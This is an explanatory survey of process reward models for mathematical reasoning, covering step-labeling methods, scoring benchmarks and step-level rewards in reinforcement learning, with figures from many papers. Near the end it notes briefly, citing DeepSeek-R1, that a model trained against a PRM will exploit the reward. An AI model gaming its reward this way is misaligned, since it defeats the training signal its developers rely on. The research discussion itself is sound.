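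The trigonometry problem comes from an OpenAI experiment in which a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 solved it in only 0.1% of attempts. If a stronger model solved it most of the time, the same first step should get a high score for likely success, although whether the step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposes one based on two rules. The answer is right if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. It follows that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition simplifies the mathematics, but real solutions break the second rule whenever a model corrects a mistake or reaches the right answer by luck.

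### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem from GSM8K, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers treated all steps before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

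Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step labels at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The labelers knew the final answers but saw no reference solutions. Seeing one might have biased them toward a particular route. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it fell in between, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. They had to pass a 30-question test before starting the main labeling.

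In that part, labelers stopped at the first negative step. This kept labeling costs down and meant they didn't have to judge steps like the third line of the apple solution, where the addition was right but started from a wrong number. The labels therefore show where a solution first failed, but nothing about the steps after that.

Lightman and colleagues mostly gave labelers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their latest PRM, and they retrained the PRM between rounds of labeling. Random solutions would have wasted much of the labelers' time, because many contain obvious mistakes that the PRM can already detect. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset ended in a correct answer, though 73.1% of the labeled steps were correct. In a later simulation, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

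### Labels from sampled continuations

Labeling steps by hand is slow, and hard mathematics needs expert annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) builds its training data without human annotators. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, a model writes several continuations from the same partial solution, and the share that reach the known answer estimates the quality of the latest step. Like RLVR, the method needs only questions with known answers.

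Suppose a model writes eight continuations from just before a step and eight from just after it:

| Continuations start | Correct answers | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| After the step | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The estimated chance of success fell by 50 points, so the step is probably a mistake. Its label could be the share of continuations that succeeded, 0.25, or a yes or no. A yes-or-no label depends on the rule as well as the samples. This step counts as correct if one successful continuation is enough, but wrong if half of them must succeed.

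With only eight samples at each point, the success rate can also appear to drop by chance. If the true probability of success were 50% both before and after a step, the model would still get at least six successes before it and at most two after it about 2% of the time. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of steps can therefore contain many of these false drops.

More samples reduce this noise but take more compute. Even with eight continuations per step, a 16-step solution requires 128. Google's *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces the number with OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to find the first error. The model first writes continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If some reach the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and if none do, it moves to the first half. Four rounds are enough for 16 steps.

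Both methods use the chance of success as a label for correctness, so they mislabel steps when the two don't match. For example, a strong model may repair a wrong step. If it corrects 23 − 20 = 13 in seven of eight continuations, that step gets a label of 0.88. *Athena* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the continuations. More than 98% of all steps were labelled correct, because the model usually reached the right answer even from a faulty start. A better model can therefore produce worse labels. It can also make a binary search place the error too late, because the search treats any success as a sign that the error is still to come.

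A solution can also reach the right answer without correcting its mistake. In Wen and colleagues' example, a model mistook a rhombus for a square but still got the right answer, 480. Every continuation that does the same counts as evidence that the mistaken assumption was correct. On a very hard problem, a correct step can look like a mistake, because if each continuation has a 0.1% chance of success, all eight will fail more than 99% of the time.

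### Labels from a stronger model

Another option is to ask a strong language model to find the errors. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave Gemini-3-Pro the problem and the correct answer, had it mark each step as valid or invalid, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to predict those marks. This is distillation again, and the smaller model will tend to learn the larger model's mistakes too.

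In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that labels from sampled continuations produced worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The team then filtered 860,000 samples, keeping the roughly 40% where the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering therefore greatly reduced the training data needed, but it's less clear that the continuations added anything to the judge's labels.

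### From labels to one score

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict each step's label as a single token after the step. The PRM can then score every step of a solution in one pass.

When the labels stop at the first error, Gadetsky and colleagues write the objective as the probability that the first error is at step j:

log P(first error at j) = log(1 − s_j) + Σ log s_t, summed over the steps t before j

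Here s_t is the PRM's score for step t, the probability that the step is correct. Suppose the PRM gives the three lines of the faulty apple solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 9% |
| None | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 9% |

The label marks step 2 as the first error, so training raises the score of step 1 and lowers the score of step 2. The calculation for that label doesn't include step 3, so the PRM learns nothing about that step from this example.

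To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. They can multiply them, take the lowest, or use only the last. Each rule would choose a different solution from these three:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| B | Three steps at 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.98, 0.30, 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.30 | **0.97** |

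The product of the step scores is the PRM's estimate of the probability that no step is wrong, as in the last row of the previous table, but it penalizes long solutions. The minimum avoids this penalty by rating a solution only by its weakest step. The last score makes sense if it already accounts for the earlier steps, as it should when the PRM has learned to predict eventual success or whether everything so far is correct. If the PRM scores each step separately, the last score does not reflect the doubtful second step in solution C.

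How step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, and counted neutral steps as either positive or negative. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of their test problems. They used the product, whereas *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score.

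### Choosing among finished answers

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's written solutions, had it write 96 solutions to each test problem, and compared ways of choosing one of them. They also had people check the reasoning in a sample of the chosen solutions that reached the right answer.

| How they chose | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
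|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

For each final answer, the researchers added up the reward models' scores for all the solutions that reached it, then chose the answer with the largest total. Three solutions that each score 0.5 and reach the answer 9 would beat a single solution that scores 0.9 and reaches 19.

Either scorer greatly reduced both kinds of error, but step labels added little to what the ORM achieved. The difference in faulty reasoning between the two was well within the disagreement among human raters. The scorers also weren't independent, because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM could recognize a sound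 step more easily than it could work out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

The way the solution-writing model was trained made a larger difference to its reasoning. One version learned from GSM8K's written solutions, and a second learned from its own attempts that reached the correct answer, as in STaR. With the most common of 96 answers taken as final, their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. But among correct answers, the reasoning was faulty in 19.8% of the second version's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the first's. In a problem about a man who uses six face masks a day, the second version wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total for two days.

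A system can also use a reward model's scores to decide when to give no answer. When Uesato and colleagues let the system skip the 30% of problems where the chosen solution had the lowest PRM scores, the error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, a set that later researchers adopted as the MATH-500 test. They also generated 100 solutions for each newer question, taken from American school exams and the AMC competitions. For each problem, they selected the solution that each reward model scored highest.

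| Test | Most common answer | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Newer exams and competitions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The MATH figures come from Lightman and colleagues' main comparison, where the PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM. Its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. The result on newer questions makes it unlikely that the lead depended on memorized problems.

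But these two scorers had learned from different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained randomly chosen solutions, while the PRM's labelers had seen mostly convincing but wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Scorers trained on outcome labels from the large PRM also did better than those trained on labels from an answer key, probably because an answer key accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Because the labels came from a model built to judge steps, the experiment shows only what happens when step labels are about as good as that model can make them.

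The two groups may disagree because they had different numbers of step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment, a scorer trained on a few step labels performed about as well as one trained on many outcome labels, and did better only when it had more step labels. Uesato and colleagues had about one-eightieth as many step labels as PRM800K contains. GSM8K is also much easier than MATH, so a wrong solution has fewer places where an ORM would have to detect the error.

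PRMs trained on automatic labels can also improve answer selection. *Math-Shepherd* reports that using a PRM to choose among a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers raised accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH. The model had already been trained by reinforcement learning with step scores. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one would have produced some of that gain without a PRM.

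### Testing the scorer itself

Best-of-N selection tests a PRM only indirectly, whereas *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find a mistake. The model reads a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, and must identify the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the test has 3,400 cases in which people marked the error positions.

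Its main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that approves every solution gets 0% accuracy on the faulty ones and 100% on the sound ones. The average of the two is 50%, but F1, their harmonic mean, is 0. A scorer that gets 50% and 90% has an F1 of 64%.

According to the same review, the PRMs available in 2024 generally failed to handle problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and often did worse than general language models that were simply asked to criticize each step. A PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K also beat many of them, which is consistent with the weaknesses of automatic labels.

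*PRMBench* (2025) groups its test cases under simplicity (such as needless or circular steps), soundness (such as steps that contradict earlier ones) and sensitivity (such as missing conditions). This grouping can show that a scorer catches bad arithmetic but accepts circular reasoning.

The direct tests and best-of-N can give very different results. When the Qwen team compared PRMs trained on sampled labels, a judge's labels and the filtered set, *ProcessBench* clearly separated the weakest PRM from the others, but all three had almost the same best-of-N scores. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer with faulty reasoning, so a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can lose a point. It also gives no credit for locating the error in a wrong solution, since rejecting the solution is enough. A PRM could therefore score well on best-of-N by behaving like an ORM.

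*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adds to the doubt. Its PRM, trained on a mixture of step and outcome labels, slightly exceeded Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's average in best-of-N on MATH-500, although the Qwen model had additional large-scale step labels. This result supports using the PRM to choose answers, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally good at checking steps.

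### Scorers that write a critique

A standard PRM has to judge each step in a single pass, however much calculation the check requires. As with solving problems, writing out the working may help. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes PRMs that produce text, either giving only a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for each step or writing a rationale before each verdict.

*GenPRM* (2025) combines written reasoning with program code that checks the step, and reports better results than earlier PRMs on *ProcessBench* and several mathematics tests. It also performs better when it uses more computation for checking. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, which starts from models trained to write long reasoning traces and learns from only 1% of PRM800K's step labels. A model that can already reason about mathematics presumably needs few examples to learn to check solutions. ThinkPRM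 can also write longer critiques to check a solution more thoroughly.

The disadvantage of writing critiques is the extra computation. If each critique takes 2,000 tokens, choosing among 64 solutions means generating 128,000 tokens, whereas a standard PRM needs one pass over each solution. Some of that computation could be used to sample more solutions instead, so the fairest comparison gives both approaches the same total computation.

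### Training without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human step labels or an answer key. They used the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to marks placed after each step:

1. Take a solution and suppose that its first error is at step j. Put a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j.
2. Have the language model compute the probability of each mark, and add up the logarithms as in the formula for the first error. A high total means that the model finds this position plausible.
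3. Put several marked solutions into one prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to propose positions with high totals.

The joint prompt could produce a high total just because every solution had its supposed error at the same step, whether or not the errors were real. The researchers had to correct for this.

On *ProcessBench*, the trained PRM was up to 15 points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution separately. It was competitive with supervised PRMs at choosing among eight answers. When choosing among 256 answers from a small Llama model, it was up to 6.9 points more accurate than taking the most common answer. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 for a supervised PRM.

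The method still had some indirect help from labels. Its training solutions came from PRM800K, where OpenAI had used answer checks and a PRM trained on human labels to select convincing solutions with wrong answers. The method may not work as well on unselected solutions, which someone with no labels would have to start from. Because the training signal comes from the language model's own judgments, training is also unlikely to correct mistakes that the model consistently approves.

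### Planting the errors

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, get exact labels by creating the mistakes themselves. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a program has verified, and change one step. For example, if the original step concludes that Ann belongs to a club, the altered one might conclude that she doesn't. The program checks that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, then recomputes the rest of the chain as if the new conclusion were true. Translating both chains into ordinary language gives a pair of solutions that are identical up to the first error, whose location is known.

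Training on these pairs made PRMs better at choosing among eight answers to logic problems. The average score over seven tests rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model, slightly above the best of the other PRMs tested. The skill carried over only weakly to mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the Llama model's F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, which is still low. The planted errors also follow fixed templates, so they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

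Chi and Wang then tested general language models on 100 of their chains, each with seven to ten steps. They measured how often a model judged a step correctly and how often it found the first error. The last column shows the chance of finding an error at step 5, calculated from the step accuracy by assuming that a model's judgments of the five steps are independent.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found | Expected for an error at step 5 |
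|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 49% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 3% |

Every model found it much harder to locate the first error than to judge single steps. The last column suggests that this is because small error rates compound. To find an error at step 5, a model must approve four sound steps and then reject the fifth. All five models did at least as well as this calculation predicts, so the gap alone does not support Chi and Wang's conclusion that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. A scorer therefore needs to be very accurate on single steps before it can reliably locate a mistake in a long solution. At 94% accuracy per step, it would get through 50 steps without a misjudgment only about 5% of the time.

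## What do step-by-step rewards add to reinforcement learning?

When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit or blame, whether it belongs to a decisive step or is filler. Step rewards are meant to direct that credit or blame to the steps that deserve it. In published comparisons, they raised accuracy by about one to ten points over outcome rewards, or let the model learn from fewer attempts. Several methods that don't train a process reward model have similar reported gains.

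Averaging over many rollouts already partly separates useful steps from incidental ones. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, so each token gets +1 in a correct rollout and −1 in a wrong one. A step that appears in all eight correct rollouts and no wrong ones gets a total of +8. The word "so" might appear by chance in five correct rollouts and three wrong ones, which gives it +2. These chance effects cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to every update.

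Most tokens seem to matter very little. *FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by the same group, which found that reinforcement learning left the model's output distribution unchanged at more than 98% of positions. Working out which tokens deserve credit is harder when a model acts repeatedly in an environment, as an agent does. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes credit assignment over long sequences as a central difficulty for agents.

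### Turning step scores into advantages

In the step-reward version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* proposed, a PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all these scores, divides by their standard deviation, and then adds up the results from each token onward:

A_t = Σ (s_j − mean) / std

Here s_j is the score of step j, and the sum runs over the token's own step and all later ones. Suppose a group contains two rollouts on the apple question, one faulty and one correct. Their six step scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.26.

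| Step | Score in faulty rollout | Advantage | Score in correct rollout | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.89 | 0.9 | +1.89 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −2.65 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.8 | +0.38 |

An outcome reward would give −1 to every token in the faulty rollout and +1 to every token in the correct one. With step scores, the wrong subtraction in step 2 gets the largest penalty. The first step of the faulty rollout is correct and has a high score, but it still gets a negative advantage because worse steps follow it. If both rollouts begin with the same line, the two updates for that line cancel out.

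DeepSeek compared the two forms on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Step scores did better on two benchmarks, but *DeepSeekMath* only plots the results as curves, without stating the size of the gain. Both forms used learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't compare step scores with an answer key.

*Math-Shepherd* gives figures for a similar comparison. It trains two fine-tuned models with PPO, using either an ORM's score at the end of each solution or a PRM's score after each step. It also tests fine-tuning the models on their own correct solutions.

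| Training | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, MATH | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Then own correct solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Or PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Or PPO with a PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The PRM did better in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and the alternative was again a learned model.

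The PRM also became less useful as the model improved. Before reinforcement learning, using it to choose among 256 of Mistral's answers to each MATH-500 problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. Afterwards, using the PRM gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the most common answer. The researchers suspect that the original PRM was too weak to judge the stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* tried to solve this problem by retraining the reward model on new rollouts mixed with 10% of the old data. This improved the results significantly, mostly in the first round.

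### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct and still be useless. If a model restates the question, for example, a PRM that checks correctness should give the step a high score, although the solution is no closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress instead:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

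These are the chances that a second model, called the prover, would reach the right answer if it took over at each point.

Progress also differs from the chance of success alone, which *Math-Shepherd* uses. Suppose a search has room for only one of two partial solutions. In the first, the latest step lowered the chance of success from 60% to 55%. In the second, it raised the chance from 10% to 30%. Ranking by chance of success keeps the first, even though its last step did harm. Setlur and colleagues combine the two measures, so a step's coefficient in training is

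coefficient = chance of success for the model in training + α × progress for the prover

where α sets the weight on progress.

The prover must be a different model from the one being trained. A policy gradient already reinforces steps that improve the model's own chance of success, so adding a reward for the model's own progress would only make the same update larger. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after both good and bad steps, and a very weak one fails after both.

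One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model in training K attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the selection always finds a correct answer when there is one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 5% to 10%:

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
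| One attempt | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Best of 4 | 19% | 34% | 16 |
| Best of 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 0.6 |

The useful step stands out with best of 4 but is almost hidden with best of 100. Setlur and colleagues also found in experiments that K should be more than 1 but not too large. A prover's usefulness depends on how well it distinguishes between the steps that the trained model writes, so even a prover weaker than that model can help.

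Process advantage verifiers (PAVs) learn to predict progress from continuations written by the prover, and were tested with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, PAVs raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome reward models (ORMs) and needed a sixth to a fifth as many samples. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the fine-tuned starting model had failed after a very large number of attempts. In search, PAVs were more than 8% more accurate than ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient.

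The search result is less direct evidence for rewarding progress, because the PAV guided the search step by step while the ORM only ranked finished solutions. A PAV also needs its own training data, which requires sampling continuations from many points in each solution.

### Token rewards from outcome labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling those continuations in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, known as PRIME. They use two language models that start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. One stays fixed as a reference. The other becomes the reward model, and the reward for a token is

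r_t = β × log(P_reward model / P_reference)

where both probabilities are for that token after the same preceding text, and β sets the scale. Added up over a whole response, these rewards give its total score. Training raises the total for responses with correct answers and lowers it for the others, so the only labels it needs are the results of the answer checks.

In the apple question, suppose the reference model gives both "3" and "13" a probability of 50% after "23 − 20 =". If training has moved the reward model's probabilities to 90% for "3" and 10% for "13", the rewards are +0.59β and −1.61β. Nobody has labeled this step, but the reward model has learned that responses containing "13" at this point tend to fail. The formula resembles the score in on-policy distillation, except that neither model here is a stronger teacher.

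The token rewards can also be read as measures of progress. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards up to a token equals a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model might continue. Each token's reward is therefore how much that token changes the average.

PRIME updates the reward model on every new batch of rollouts, which addresses the weakness of *Math-Shepherd*'s fixed PRM. It also keeps the outcome reward alongside the token rewards. Starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME raised the average score on a set of reasoning tests by 15.1 points. Outcome rewards alone would have produced part of that gain, and models from this series can improve even with random rewards. In the more informative comparison, against outcome rewards alone, PRIME reached the same training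 reward in 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

### Credit without a process reward model

PPO already assigns credit to individual tokens through its value model. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found that these value models were barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps in reasoning tasks.

VinePPO replaces the value model with sampled continuations, which *Math-Shepherd* uses to label steps. A step's advantage is the change in the share of continuations that succeed, from before the step to after it. VinePPO repeats the sampling throughout training, so the estimates always describe the current model.

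On GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO beat standard PPO with as few as a ninth of the updates and as little as a third of the running time. VinePPO measures the model's own progress, so by Setlur and colleagues' argument, its average update should be the same as with outcome rewards. The benefit must therefore come from less noise in each update.

As with step labels, this sampling takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates. The method also requires the model to restart from the middle of an attempt, which is easy with text but harder for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

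*GRPO-VPS* (2026) instead assigns credit to each step based on how the model's own confidence changes as it works through a problem. This method scored higher than one using a Skywork reward model at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it shortened responses by about a third.

*FIPO*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, weights each token by what happens to the text that follows it. After sampling a batch of rollouts, the algorithm makes several updates. As it does so, it tracks how much the updated model's log-probability for each token has changed since sampling:

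weight_t = exp(Σ γ^(k − t) × change in log P(token k))

The sum runs from token t to the end of the rollout, and γ makes the influence of later tokens fade by half every 32 tokens. The weight multiplies the token's ordinary advantage. In the main experiment, FIPO limited it to between 1 and 1.2:

| Sum of later changes | Weight before the limit | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
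| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.2 |

FIPO can increase a token's influence by up to 20% but never reduce it. It has no independent information about whether a step is right, and only amplifies the changes that training is already making. One run without a filter for extreme values collapsed at around training step 70.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on the public dataset from *DAPO* and compared the result with DAPO itself:

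| Method | AIME 2024, one attempt | Most common of 32 answers | Pass@32 | AIME 2025, one attempt | Most common of 32 answers | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 50% | 60% | 80% | 38% | 47% | 63% |
| FIPO | 56% | 73% | 83% | 43% | 50% | 67% |

The gains in pass@32 are about one more solved problem on each test. *FIPO* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Several PPO variants reach similar accuracy, but *FIPO* says they rely on value models built from models fine-tuned on long traces, so some of their gains may come from those traces.

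With FIPO, the average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. Later in training, the model began to check its answers by a second method, for example by switching from algebra to geometry, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*. *GRPO-VPS* improved accuracy with shorter responses, so finer credit assignment doesn't always lengthen a model's reasoning.

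### Are outcome labels enough in theory?

PRIME, VinePPO and FIPO all get finer-grained credit from ordinary answer checks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this might work. It proves that, if the data covers the relevant steps well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Outcome labels had seemed much weaker because a learner that sees only total rewards might need examples of nearly every combination of steps.

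The difference between polynomial and exponential growth is enormous. The factors below are illustrations, not the theorem's exact bound:

| Number of steps, H | Polynomial factor, such as H² | Exponential factor, such as 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10^30 |

Needing 10,000 times as much data could make a method impractical, even though theorists consider a polynomial factor modest. The theorem gives an upper limit, so the actual increase may be much smaller, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from step labels.

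The coverage condition is also hard to meet, because the data has to include the situations a good model would reach and the steps it would take there. For a language model, the situation at step 50 is all the text so far, so covering it means having already sampled most of a good solution. A base model that fails in every rollout may have no such data.

The theorem also assumes that step labels and outcome labels describe the same reward, with the outcome equal to the sum of the step rewards. An annotator who marks a wrong step in a solution that reached the right answer by luck adds information that the final answer doesn't contain, and the theorem doesn't show that outcome data could recover it. It also doesn't cover computation or how efficiently an algorithm such as GRPO uses its data.

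Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that progress measured under any model can serve as an optimal process reward, because the changes across the steps add up to the final result minus the starting chance of success. If a prover's chance of success goes from 20% to 50%, then 40%, then 100%, the changes are +30, −10 and +60 points, which sum to 80. Choosing another prover changes the starting chance and how credit is divided among the steps, but correct solutions still have the highest total.

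Setlur and colleagues' advice to choose the prover carefully is consistent with this theorem. The theorem concerns which behavior earns the most reward in the end, while the choice of prover affects how quickly a model finds that behavior. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie likewise suggest that any gap between outcome and step rewards in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

### Steps that a program can check

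For some problems, a program can verify the intermediate results without a learned scorer. In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a set of geometry problems from formally verified proofs and turned the proof steps into numerical sub-goals. For example, if a proof shows that segments AB and CD are equal, the model has to give the ratio of their lengths, which is 1. The last sub-goal is the answer to the original problem.

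The reward is the share of sub-goals that the model gets right. Suppose four attempts at a problem with five sub-goals all end in a wrong answer:

| Sub-goals correct | Outcome reward | Advantage | Sub-goal reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.41 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.41 |

With an outcome reward, the model would learn nothing from this group, but partial credit lets it learn from failed attempts. GRPO still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so partial credit doesn't improve credit assignment within the attempt. The list of sub-goals also gives the model part of the plan.

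Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models, which can read diagrams, on 256 of these problems. Their headline gain of 9.7 points in geometry compares the 7-billion-parameter model with its state before training. To find out what the sub-goals added, it is better to compare them with a reward for the final answer alone. The published averages for that comparison include sub-goal accuracy on Chen and colleagues' own test, which the reward directly trains. Leaving that test out, the average final-answer accuracy on the other ten tests is:

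| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Final answer only | 39.6% | 37.7% |
| Share of sub-goals | 44.8% | 39.9% |

Training with sub-goals beat answer-only training by about 5 points for the larger model and 2 for the smaller. About a third of the larger model's gain comes from a single test, GeoPQA-Valid, where answer-only training had lowered the score from 57.0% to 42.6%. Another experiment gives better evidence that the intermediate checks helped. Chen and colleagues hid some of the sub-goals during training, and average accuracy over five tests fell steadily as they hid more, from 37.0% with all the sub-goals to 33.5% with only the final answer.

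In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found a larger difference with a much smaller model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using different mixtures of a step reward and an outcome reward. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
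|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The test has 1,319 questions, so the 10-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to come from the choice of questions. But each row comes from a single training run, and ordinary variation between runs makes the gap less certain. Accuracy was more than 4 points lower when a small step reward was added to the outcome reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but variation between runs could also explain the drop.

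The step reward also used more information, since it drew on full reference solutions while the outcome reward used only their answers. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward partly checked the outcome too. These results come from a half-billion-parameter model solving grade-school problems. A larger model that already does most of the arithmetic correctly might gain much less.

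Higher accuracy didn't come with sounder reasoning in this experiment. In a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the traces from the model trained on steps alone were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims an improvement in step validity. The step-trained model wrote longer solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. When the reward gave 90% of the weight to steps and 10% to the final answer, 60% of the traces were valid.

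## Where do process reward models fail?

DeepSeek tried a process reward model (PRM) while developing R1 and dropped it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, once a PRM supplies the reward, the model being trained will exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes extra computation and complicates training.

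DeepSeek found that its PRM was good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small for the computation it took. DeepSeek also says that its own failure with PRMs doesn't show that they can't work. Its discussion gives no figures, so the evidence has to come from other groups.

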